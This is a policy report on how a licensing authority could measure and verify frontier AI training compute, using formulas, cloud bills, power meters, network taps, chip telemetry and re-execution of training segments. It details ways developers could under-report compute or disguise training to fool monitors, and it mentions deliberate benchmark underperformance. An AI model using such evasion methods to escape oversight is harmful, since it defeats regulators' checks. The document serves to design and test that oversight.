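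A developer that commits its chips ten days before training and takes the full two weeks allowed to notify the Commission will do so on the fourth day of the run. That is lawful under a reporting duty, but a licensing authority must approve the run before it starts. It would need an application at the design stage, when the compute figure is still rough, and a firmer figure once the developer has reserved the chips.

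Under the proposal, the developer would submit the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation, the number format, the size of the dataset, the shortest and longest planned duration, and its estimation method at the commitment stage. An authority can use these to redo the calculation. The scheme works less well for continuously trained models, which have no single moment of commitment. The suggested alternative is for the developer to give notice when it commits to a programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

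### Two formulas

The first formula uses the design of the model:

**FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

A token is one of the small units into which the developer splits the training data. To process a token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter, for a total of six. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the calculation includes only those. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so an inspector who counted all of them would get a total about 18 times too high.

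The second formula uses the machines:

**FLOP = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation**

Peak speed is the chip's theoretical maximum, as listed on the manufacturer's datasheet. Utilisation is the share of that speed the run achieved. Language model training typically reaches only 20–60% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and for other chips to finish.

The Commission's guidelines let a developer use either method, according to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. Erben and colleagues would require both, since comparing the results can expose errors. If an authority could require only one, Erben and colleagues would prefer the hardware formula, because it works for any training technique and reveals less about the model. But it can't separate techniques that run on the same chips, and it doesn't count computation on another company's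 machines.

### A worked example: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published the inputs for both formulas when it released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Its technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, gives 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta reports the same total. The formula leaves out some operations whose number grows with the length of the text, but Erben and colleagues found that a detailed count came to 4.06 × 10²⁵ operations, only slightly more.

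For the second formula, Meta's model card gives 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. With the paper's figure of 16,384 chips, that is about 78 days. In the 16-bit format that Meta used, an H100 has a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second:

(30.84 × 10⁶ hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP at full utilisation

Meta reports a utilisation of 38–43%, depending on how it configured the cluster. The table shows how much the compute estimate depends on utilisation.

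| Assumed utilisation | Hardware estimate | Ratio to the first formula |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (low end of the typical range) | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 0.58 |
| 38% (Meta's lowest) | 4.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.10 |
| 43% (Meta's highest) | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.25 |
| 60% (high end of the typical range) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.74 |
| 100% (theoretical maximum) | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.90 |

With Meta's own utilisation, the two methods differ by 10–25%. Some of that gap probably comes from crashes and restarts, when the chips were in use but the training made no progress. The estimates would match at a utilisation of about 35%.

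An authority can check most of these inputs without relying on the developer. It can count chips from sales records, look up their peak speed, and count the parameters if it has access to the weights. But the utilisation and the number of tokens come from the developer's own logs, so each formula has one input that is easy to misstate. A developer using H100s could also halve its hardware estimate by training in an 8-bit number format and declaring a 16-bit one, because the chip is twice as fast in 8-bit.

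### Comparing the estimates

In their JRC paper, Erben and colleagues call their main test "concordance". The authority compares the hardware estimate with the parameter estimate, then both with anything else it knows about the run. In Epoch AI's data on 23 models, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Earlier work by Sevilla and others found that they could differ by up to a factor of 2 even when nobody was hiding anything. Erben and colleagues treat a gap of more than a factor of 10 as implausible and therefore as evidence of non-compliance.

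This leaves a lot of room for under-reporting near a limit. A developer licensed for up to 10²⁶ FLOP could use 1.8 × 10²⁶ and declare 9 × 10²⁵ by reporting half its true utilisation. If its estimate from parameters and tokens is honest, the two estimates differ by a factor of 2, which an inspector would have to accept as normal. If the developer also reports half the tokens, the estimates agree. A run that used nine times the limit could show a gap of a factor of 9, which is still below the paper's threshold for evidence.

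For factors between 2 and 10 they offer no firm rule, although the authority can ask for the inputs and a fuller justification. A wide margin is defensible for the AI Act, where the threshold sorts models by order of magnitude and a developer slightly above it only takes on extra duties. A licensing authority could not accept such a wide margin. It could require closer checks on any run that declares more than half of its limit, so that an honest error of a factor of 2 would no longer hide a violation.

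The paper also proposes averaging the two estimates to decide whether a run has crossed the threshold, but its main text uses the geometric mean and its annex uses the harmonic mean. For estimates of 0.75 × 10²⁵ and 1.4 × 10²⁵, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10²⁵, just above the EU threshold, and the harmonic mean is 0.98 × 10²⁵, just below it. A developer could also reduce either average by lowering whichever estimate is easier to manipulate. Using the higher estimate would be safer for enforcing a ceiling, though it would sometimes penalise an honest developer for a cautious estimate.

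Reinforcement learning makes an innocent mismatch more likely. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes 6. If the model generates four tokens for each one the developer trains on, the total is 4 × 2 + 6 = 14 operations per parameter for every training token, more than twice what the simple formula gives. The problem hardly arose for Llama 3.1 405B, because fine-tuning took only about 1% as much compute as pretraining, by a rough JRC estimate. For DeepSeek-R1, post-training took about 20% of the total. An authority would need a separate calculation for each stage, including the attempts the developer discarded.

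Checking concordance takes few resources, and the Commission could start with the information that Article 91 already lets it request. But Erben and colleagues concede that the check can't detect fraud, because every figure may still come from the developer. It catches mistakes and careless lies. The authority needs a record from someone other than the developer to catch a careful lie.

### Electricity meters and cloud bills

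The power supplier's meter is one such record. An authority can estimate the chip-hours by dividing the energy a cluster used by the power each chip draws, then put them into the hardware formula. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure for a ten-thousand-chip cluster implies one kilowatt per chip. At that rate, training Llama 3.1 405B would have used about 31 gigawatt-hours. The model card lists only the chip's rated 700 watts, which leaves out cooling and other equipment, so an inspector who divided the meter reading by that figure would get 44 million chip-hours instead of 31 million. The estimate would also include any other work at the site, and the authority would still have to rely on the developer for the utilisation figure.

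If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company has better evidence. Cloud companies already keep billing information and can get basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concludes that this information is probably enough to recognise some kinds of work, including training a frontier model, and to measure how much compute it used. Checking what data the developer used, or whether it ran a particular safety test, would require access to the developer's code and data.

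Erben and colleagues describe two ways to estimate FLOP from such records. The simpler way multiplies the peak speed of all the rented chips by the rental time and an assumed utilisation. The more precise way uses traffic within and between the chips and servers to estimate their utilisation. Both give only an upper bound on the size of the run, because the customer may have used some of the time for experiments or serving users, or left chips idle.

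The upper bound from a bill can be too loose to show that a run stayed within a limit. If Meta had rented its chips, the bill for 30.84 million chip-hours would have shown only that the run used no more than 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is nearly three times the actual figure and too high to rule out a breach of a 10²⁶ limit. The authority could rule out a breach by assuming that no run exceeds 60% utilisation, but the bound would then depend on an assumption about typical training as well as on the bill.

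In 2026, a leading developer's company-wide records give a far looser bound. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. The JRC study cites a training cost of roughly $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $70 million, less than 1% of that quarter's spending. Even if the true cost is several times higher, the authority can learn almost nothing about the size of one run from total spending. It needs records for the particular cluster and period, and some way to tell training from other work.

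A developer can also split a run between cloud companies. Each bill then gives an upper limit for only one part of the run, and the authority has to find all the bills before it can add them up. The EU faces a further obstacle because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and Article 91 applies to developers, not to their suppliers. Erben and colleagues suggest starting with a voluntary arrangement in which developers prove their compliance with records they request from their cloud companies. A licensing authority could make such records a condition of the licence, so that it would not need to compel a foreign cloud company to provide them.

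None of this helps much if the developer owns the data centre. Meta trained Llama on its own cluster, so there was no independent bill to inspect. Where the developer and the cloud company are separate but closely tied by investment, the cloud company has less reason to contradict its customer. Heim and colleagues argue that a developer shouldn't escape record-keeping duties by classing its chip use as internal. That would ensure the records exist, but they would still be declared evidence.

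In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen propose that each AI company keep an internal, audited ledger of all its workloads in chip-hours, with details such as the type of work, the user, the model and the training code. The ledger is meant to verify a slowdown of AI development by showing how a company divides all its compute, but it could also isolate a single run. They argue that the basic version isn't robust enough, because companies would have strong reasons to misclassify work, but that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to do so. That would be much better than a factor of 2, though the 6% figure comes from their reasoning rather than from a trial.

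Developers have begun to publish some of this information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* shows how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators to monitor such figures, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. If these evaluators could read the workload logs directly, they could corroborate a compute figure even at a developer that owned its data centres. Unlike an inspector with legal powers, however, they could stay only as long as the company continued to invite them.

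### Usage records signed by the chip

A chip could also count its own operations. Its manufacturer would build in a secret key and a protected counter. At regular intervals the chip would sign the count with its key, and the authority would check the signature against a public key from the manufacturer. If the developer changed the count afterwards, the signature would no longer match. The authority would add up the signed counts from every chip in the cluster to get a total that did not depend on the developer's reported utilisation, the weakest input in the hardware formula.

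Part of the technology needed to count a training run's compute already exists. Nvidia's H100 can produce a signed statement of its identity and the software that controls it, which lets a customer check that the chip is genuine and in a known state, but the statement does not include a count of the operations in a training run. Yonadav Shavit published a fuller design in 2023 that combines activity logs on the chip with regular inspections and tracking of the chip supply. Erben and colleagues discussed this design in 2025 and judged that the necessary technology was not yet available and that a comprehensive system would need the cooperation of governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers.

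Even a working counter would leave gaps. Chips without one would be missing from the total, so the authority would need a reliable inventory of the cluster. Someone who extracted a chip's key could forge its records, so the design also needs physical inspections. Because the count would include everything the chip did, the authority would need a way to link it to the declared run, such as re-executing sampled parts of the run. Signed usage records are, for now, a promising design for future chips, so an authority that began licensing in 2027 would have to work with meters, bills and developers' logs.

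### What the number tells an authority

If the authority establishes that a run took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it knows whether the developer kept to the limit. But the limit exists because of what large models might be able to do, and Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* quotes the Commission's description of training compute as an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

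The case for using compute as a proxy rests on pretraining. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models in which larger runs generally produced models that predicted text better. Compute also somewhat predicts benchmark scores combined across many tasks, but it poorly predicts performance on any single task.

Post-training weakens the link between compute and capability. The JRC paper describes a model with 1.3 billion parameters that improved from 45% to 68% on a test of school mathematics after extra training that took about 2% of the original compute. That little extra training would hardly affect whether a model exceeds a limit on total FLOP. If the skill were dangerous, the authority would need to find it by testing the model.

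On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

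*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, and quotes Kaplan's remark that many of the models had used "considerably less". Commenter Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" allows exceptions, and that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10²⁶. Anthropic did not publish a figure for each model, so both the claim and its exceptions are declared evidence.

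If the claim is right, some existing proposals set their thresholds too high. Erben and colleagues recommended in 2025 that the EU raise its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ so the Commission could focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That threshold, which California's law also uses, would have missed most of the Claude models of 2026. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre would ban runs only above 10²⁷, more than ten times the size of runs that have already advanced the frontier.

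The overestimates also undermine another check in the JRC study. The study suggests inferring a model's compute from its benchmark scores and investigating models that perform unusually well for the compute their developers declared. A developer with better algorithms can produce the same mismatch as one that under-reports. Outsiders who overestimated the compute behind Claude would have had grounds to suspect Anthropic of lying, even if its figures were accurate. Such a mismatch is a reason to ask for logs, but only weak evidence of a violation.

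BackslashN worries about international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. If a run below 10²⁶ FLOP can produce a frontier model, and algorithms keep improving, dangerous training may soon fit on clusters that nobody monitors. The arithmetic partly supports this. At 40% utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, which is a large and expensive installation but a small fraction of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips.

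Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) made the general case against these thresholds before most of this evidence existed. According to Erben and colleagues' summary, Hooker argues that the link between compute and capability is increasingly unpredictable, with small models often outperforming larger ones. She also argues that the thresholds lack a clear scientific basis, ignore data quality and better training methods, and will soon be out of date. She adds that the rules don't explain how to count compute for newer architectures.

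The JRC paper accepts much of this. It proposes using compute to identify the most advanced models of the day rather than a fixed level of danger, and having a permanent expert body adjust the threshold as algorithms improve. For the measurement problem, it proposes the hardware formula, which works for any architecture. For small but dangerous models, it notes that the AI Act lets the Commission designate a model as having systemic risk on other grounds, whatever its compute.

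That last reply is persuasive for the AI Act, but it doesn't apply to a licence for training. The Commission can designate a small model after someone has discovered what it can do. An authority that approves runs in advance has no model to test, and if it exempts a run because of its size, it may never examine the resulting model. It could lower the threshold, but would then have to process many more applications. The JRC paper's forecasts of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by dates up to August 2026 were so uncertain that they ranged from 25 to about 2,000.

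They also named two developments that would undermine compute thresholds. One was a shift towards post-training existing models with little compute, which they said would make the thresholds useless. They saw no sign of this shift in 2025. The other was algorithms improving faster than compute grows, and Kaplan's account suggests that this has at least partly happened at one leading developer.

The alternatives to a compute threshold also have problems. A threshold based on training cost would measure much the same thing as compute, and would also need adjusting as chips get cheaper. Benchmark scores are available only after training, and a developer can make a model underperform on purpose. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan welcomed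 the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve in response. Loss reflects improvements in algorithms, which a FLOP count does not, and an authority could measure it on checkpoints during a run. But it covers only pretraining, so a developer could stay within a loss limit and still make the model much more capable through reinforcement learning.

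## Detecting training that was not declared

Chip-hours, cloud bills and token counts can establish the size of a declared run, but they would look the same if the developer were also training secretly on other chips. Suppose an authority licenses a run of up to 10²⁶ FLOP and correctly measures 8 × 10²⁵ on the declared cluster. The developer could copy the weights to another site and train them for a further 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put the model over the limit. It could also train a larger model elsewhere without a licence and use the licensed run to appear compliant.

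To detect undeclared training, a regulator licensing one run also needs evidence about the developer's other chips, because a leading developer has enough of them for many runs of that size. Even a small undeclared run can matter, since a little post-training can make a model much more capable.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides the search for undeclared work into two tasks: accounting for everything that runs in known data centres, and making sure that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. The paper considers states that are determined to hide a violation, and work that occupies thousands of chips for months. A national authority has an easier task in one respect, because a company has auditors, landlords and staff who can quit and talk. But the authority may also care about post-training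 on a much smaller scale.

### Registers of chips and customers

The least intrusive method is to keep records. The owner of a large cluster tells the authority the cluster's location and how many chips of each type it has, and a cloud company records who rents its chips. ControlAI's proposed compute licence relies on such records.

A register entry is declared evidence, which chipmakers' delivery records can corroborate. Tracing the chips that no entry accounts for is probably the best way to find an unregistered site. Epoch AI, which has no legal powers, has traced all but 4.5 million of the world's frontier chips to their owners. If the untraced chips were as fast as H100s, they would fill about 140 clusters, each able to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Most of them are presumably in ordinary data centres, and an authority that could demand delivery records would trace more of them. But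 it would have to trace more than 99% of them before too few were left for one such run.

Export law offers a partial model for monitoring rented chips. A US rule in the Federal Register (2026) of 15 January requires companies in China that receive certain American chips to run rigorous know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorised users from accessing the chips remotely. A licensing authority could use similar records to learn which developers rent chips and where, but not what they compute. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, considers another weakness, that training spread over many sites can escape a register of large clusters.

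### Satellites and power meters

An authority can look for unregistered sites in satellite images. A cluster of 32,000 H100s draws about 32 megawatts, so it needs a substation and a lot of cooling equipment, which are both visible from above. But Baker and colleagues count satellite images among the less robust supplements to their main methods. An image can show that a data centre exists, but a developer could run undeclared training in part of a data centre the authority already knows about.

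A fast enough electricity meter can help distinguish training from serving customers. During training, thousands of chips repeatedly compute at the same time, then pause to exchange results. The whole site's power draw rises and falls with them, about once a second. When chips serve customers, requests arrive at irregular times, so the power draw has no steady rhythm. A training run should stand out as a narrow line when an analyst breaks the meter readings down by frequency.

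The line's frequency drifts, however, because each step waits for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or develop faults. A test that looks for one fixed frequency cannot follow it. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) borrowed a method from passive sonar and gravitational-wave research that searches for the most likely path of a drifting frequency through noise. They applied it to simulated power readings from a data centre that had declared only inference (the use of a finished model) as its main work. In five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The method needs at least two readings a second, so a meter that records only a total for each quarter of an hour would be useless.

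They also simulated eight ways to disguise the training. The most effective one hid it in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. The day-long test is more practical because an honest site would set it off only once in almost three years, compared with about three times a day for the five-minute test. In small training experiments, a developer who disguised the training also needed 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute to get an equally good model.

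These are good results for such a cheap instrument, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test it at a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar cycle could cause false alarms. The study also compares a site that serves customers with one that secretly trains instead. At the site of the licensed run, the rhythm is expected, so the authority would have to detect a second run behind the first, which is a different problem. The method looks best suited to sites that the developer has declared for inference only.

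Total energy use puts only a loose ceiling on hidden work. The same three researchers estimated that ceiling from measurements of Nvidia A100 chips, and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives it as a fraction of what the machine could do at full speed on its declared work. In the worst case the fraction is 1.16, so the authority can't use energy readings to rule out hidden work larger than the machine's entire declared capacity. Their experiments showed that at least 0.41 was achievable. With several further restrictions, including re-execution of the declared work, the ceiling falls to 0.059. If that figure held for a site that could perform 10²⁷ FLOP during the licence period, the ceiling would still allow 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of hidden work, more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

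### Taps at the edge of the network

A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable. It is more intrusive than a power meter because the data includes customers' questions and the model's answers, which the developer will want to keep private. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, makes taps the default way of collecting evidence. An isolated facility would then examine a random sample of records that the developer could no longer change.

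Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, worked out a detailed design for such a tap in June. All traffic between a data centre and the outside world would pass through a gateway, which handles it as follows:

1. The gateway removes places where a message could hide. It overwrites spare fields in the packet headers with random values and sends the packets on at fixed times. The developer and the authority generate the random values jointly, so neither can choose them.
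2. It computes a commitment for each batch of data. This is a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the content without revealing it.
3. It sends the commitments, and nothing else, to the authority. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the developer a copy, so the developer can check that no secrets leave with them.
4. The developer stores the original data. The authority later picks commitments at random, and the developer must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work produces the same result.

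Sampling in the last step limits how many records the authority has to check. If a share p of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one of them in k checks is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance, however much traffic the site handles. If the developer falsifies only one record in ten thousand, the chance falls to 27%, and the authority would need about 32,000 checks to get back to 96%.

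Nobody has built the gateway yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Other researchers have built similar traffic-cleaning devices that work at that speed.

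A more basic limit is that the gateway covers only what leaves the site, not what the chips do inside it. A developer could still train a model there, but would have trouble getting the weights out. The weights are only hard to remove if the gateway is the only way out, so the building also needs physical monitoring. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits per second within its legitimate traffic, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. They think exactly repeatable inference could reduce this leak to almost nothing, and some developers already have software that makes inference repeatable.

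Once the records are secure, the authority still has to decide whether the computing work they describe was training. Reading the developer's code would settle many cases but would expose trade secrets. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes testing for compartmentalisation, a property that inference naturally has and frontier training cannot have. A data centre would prove that all its work has this property without revealing confidential information.

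The intuition is that a chatbot's answer depends on a fixed set of weights and one conversation, so anyone who has both can reproduce it with little computing. The weights at the end of a training run depend on all the training data and every update. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, more than fifteen million times the length of a one-million-token prompt. If every output of a site could be traced to a small input and a small computation, the site could not be hosting a run like that.

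The paper argues that no data centre could pass its protocols while carrying out a frontier training run, even with training algorithms designed for the purpose. This is a much stronger claim than a detection rate because it covers all possible algorithms, including those nobody has invented yet. Other researchers should therefore try hard to find flaws in the argument before an authority relies on it. The argument covers only frontier runs, so an authority worried about a small amount of hidden post-training would need separate evidence.

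### Measuring at the chip

The most direct evidence comes from the chips. Nvidia's chips continually report their power draw, temperature, clock speed and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine such readings once a second on nine types of chip, from a laptop's graphics card to the B200, a leading data-centre chip. They made 1,404 recordings: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. A classifier trained on these recordings could tell training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

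The classifier works partly because learning from a token takes more energy than only processing it. Learning requires about three times as many operations, and a developer can't avoid them without giving up the learning. Rahman and Tajdari went through five rounds of disguising the training and improving the classifier. Against the hardest disguises, it detected 43–87% of training when the disguise was new to it and 100% when it was not. On machines with several chips working together (up to eight), it detected at least 99.6% of disguised training. This is encouraging, since large runs always use many chips.

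The classifier also flagged about 3% of innocent work, so an authority that checked 10,000 chips serving customers could expect about 300 false flags per check. It would have to look for groups of chips that the classifier repeatedly flagged together.

A bigger difficulty is that software on the developer's own machines collects the readings and could replace them with false ones. If the developer rents its chips, an independent cloud company can collect the readings instead, and the method could be useful fairly soon. For a developer that owns its data centre, Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only with new hardware protections. The chip would have to sign the readings and prevent tampering with them, and the monitoring software would need protection too.

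An authority can get around this problem by attaching its own instrument. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the cables that supply an Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the optimiser's update to the weights. During this step, the chip spends most of its time moving data in and out of memory, which makes its power draw unusually quiet.

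The researchers then recorded training under four disguises. For each disguise, they tested a classifier that had learned from the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48–88% under the fourth. Adding a rule that checked for the weight update raised the lowest result to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

Both classifiers depend on examples of training, including any disguised forms the authority has thought of. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that relies on examples of the declared work instead. An inspector records the chip's supply current during that work and afterwards flags anything that looks different. This fits a licence well, because the authority can require the developer to declare everything its chips do and treat anything else as a breach until the developer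 explains it.

Kimpson recorded the current drawn by one H200 for 23.4 hours. The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and idling. On the test day, Kimpson hid training episodes lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes inside declared inference. The monitor found all 188 episodes that counted, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The false-alarm figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those 8.8 hours and generated answers for less than half an hour. The monitor raised no alarm in that half hour, but with so little data the true rate could be as high as six an hour, too many to investigate across thousands of chips. The declared work also came from a single model with 168 million parameters. A commercial site may serve dozens of much larger models under constantly changing demand, and the inspector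 would have to record all of them.

The reference recording is the monitor's weak point. If it leaves out some of the declared work, the monitor may raise constant alarms, which the authority would notice quickly. In one test without idle time in the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle period. But if training gets into the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training and still stay quiet during declared work, so it appears to be working properly. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording, spread it over several days, and later test the monitor with training they have arranged themselves. Recording over several days is necessary because a monitor with a reference from a single session flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

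Kimpson also ran Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on these recordings. The version built with examples of disguised training caught all three runs of one type of hidden training, but it also classified all the prompt reading as training. The version built without such examples made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but completely missed one of the three hidden runs. The chip and probe were the same types as in the original study, but the sampling and workloads differed. An authority that bought a ready-made classifier could not have known which of these results to expect.

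| Study | Measurement | Test material | Undisguised training | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole site | Simulation | At least 96% detected | At least 87% detected over a day |
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own readings | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply current | 930 recordings on one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with an extra rule |
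| Kimpson | Supply current, compared with a reference | 23.4 hours on one H200 | At least 99.9% of recording windows flagged | At least 99.9% of recording windows flagged |

The last row does not show that Kimpson's method is the best, because the tests did not include the disguise that had worked best against the two earlier classifiers. The experiments were also far below frontier scale. Gargiulo and Kulp used models of 4 to 21 billion parameters and recorded only fine-tuning. Rahman and Tajdari trained models of up to 70 billion parameters, but on no more than eight chips.

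Attaching probes to a whole cluster would be a large job, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect it to require inspectors on site almost continuously. Random sampling could help here too. If a hidden run occupied 5% of a site's chips, 100 randomly placed and fully reliable probes would all miss it only about 0.6% of the time, provided the developer did not know where they were. No current European or American power clearly lets an authority attach such instruments, so they would have to be a condition of the licence.

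Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that developers could probably get around monitoring devices, inside or outside the chip, until research had made substantial progress. They thought whistleblower programmes and staff interviews needed much less preparation. The 2026 studies are part of that progress, but none of them included measurements on a frontier cluster, so an authority that started work next year would still depend heavily on whistleblowers and interviews.

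### Reinforcement learning

Much of the work in reinforcement learning is inference, because the model has to generate the attempts it learns from. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that restrictions aimed at training may therefore do little to limit reinforcement learning. An authority that only wants to measure a run faces the same problem.

In the earlier example of a model that generates four tokens for each one it trains on, generation takes 8 of every 14 operations, so even a perfect classifier would label 57% of the computation as inference. If the authority counted only the computation labeled as training, it would record a run of 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP as 6 × 10²⁵, which is below a limit of 10²⁶.

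The measurement studies offer little guidance on detecting undeclared reinforcement learning. Neither Kimpson nor Gargiulo and Kulp recorded any, and Rahman and Tajdari do not list it as a category of workload. Comparing a chip's electrical current with a reference recording may not help either, because a chip that generates attempts for training probably draws current in much the same way as one that generates answers for customers. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the website LessWrong, argues that checking only totals, such as the share of compute that goes to training, reveals too little about what a developer is doing.

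It may be better to check the weights themselves. A model that serves customers typically runs on the same weights for weeks, while reinforcement learning keeps replacing them. If the developer had to give the authority a commitment for every set of weights its chips load, it would need to explain frequent changes at a site declared for inference. MIRI's design has the related aim of checking that a site runs only approved models. The developer would also have to declare where it generates the attempts for the licensed run, because the JRC's definition counts that computation towards the run's total, even in a data centre that otherwise only serves customers.

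## Checking that the declared run produced the model

An authority may measure the declared run correctly, find no sign of other training, and still receive a model that the run did not produce. The developer could have trained on different data than it recorded, started from an older model instead of random weights, or left out a few days of training. The bills and meter readings would look much the same in each case, and nobody can read a model's history from its finished weights. To connect the model to the record, the authority has to test whether the recorded steps lead to those weights.

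Most proposals have the authority repeat randomly chosen stretches of the run, called segments. Anyone who starts from a saved checkpoint and trains on the same data in the same order will, after a few dozen steps, have very nearly the weights that the developer had at that point. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, and even an honest developer would fail the test. Two runs from different random starting weights end in different, equally valid models, as Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues point out in *SciCheck* (2026), and small numerical differences between chips make even runs with the same starting weights drift apart.

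### Shavit's scheme

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, combined this idea with evidence from the chips. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The scheme has five steps:

1. At random moments, a chip's built-in software pauses the chip, copies the weights in its memory to the developer's storage, and computes a commitment to them. The chip keeps this fingerprint where the developer can't change it, or signs it and sends it to a server that the authority trusts. If the timing were predictable, the developer could swap in other weights just beforehand.
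2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings, the random seed, the data in the order of use, and checkpoints at regular intervals.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register. They compare the serial numbers, read the fingerprints and look for signs of tampering.
4. For each fingerprint, the developer must produce the transcript of the run that led to it.
5. The authority re-executes some segments of that transcript. It loads one checkpoint, trains on the recorded data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

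One chip holds only a piece of a large model, but that piece contains millions or billions of numbers, which depend on everything that happened earlier in the run. A developer who invented a transcript would have to make it lead to the same numbers. Shavit considers it plausible but unproven that this is very difficult. Once a transcript has passed, the authority can use it to add up the compute, examine the data and test the model.

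Inspectors need to examine surprisingly few chips. If each one has a probability q of holding a fingerprint from the run, the number of inspections needed to find at least one with probability p is

**n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)**

In one of Shavit's examples, a developer owns 100,000 H100s and spreads a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP over a year, using about 4% of the chips. Each chip logs a fingerprint every ten days on average, so a chip used in the run has a 95% chance of having logged at least one in the past 30 days. The chance that a randomly inspected chip holds a fingerprint from the run, q, is therefore about 0.038, and about 60 inspections a year give a 90% chance of catching the run. A run of about 10²⁵ FLOP uses fewer chips and would need about 770 inspections a year for the same chance. These figures assume that the run continues to at least twice the stated size, because a fingerprint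 logged before the run reaches the limit doesn't show that the developer went past it.

No chipmaker appears to offer software that logs weights in this way, and many chips already in use may be impossible to upgrade. An authority could still have the developer commit to its checkpoints during the run, then re-execute segments itself later. This would let the authority confirm directly that the sampled steps are genuine, but it would need other evidence that they ran on the declared chips.

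### How many segments to repeat

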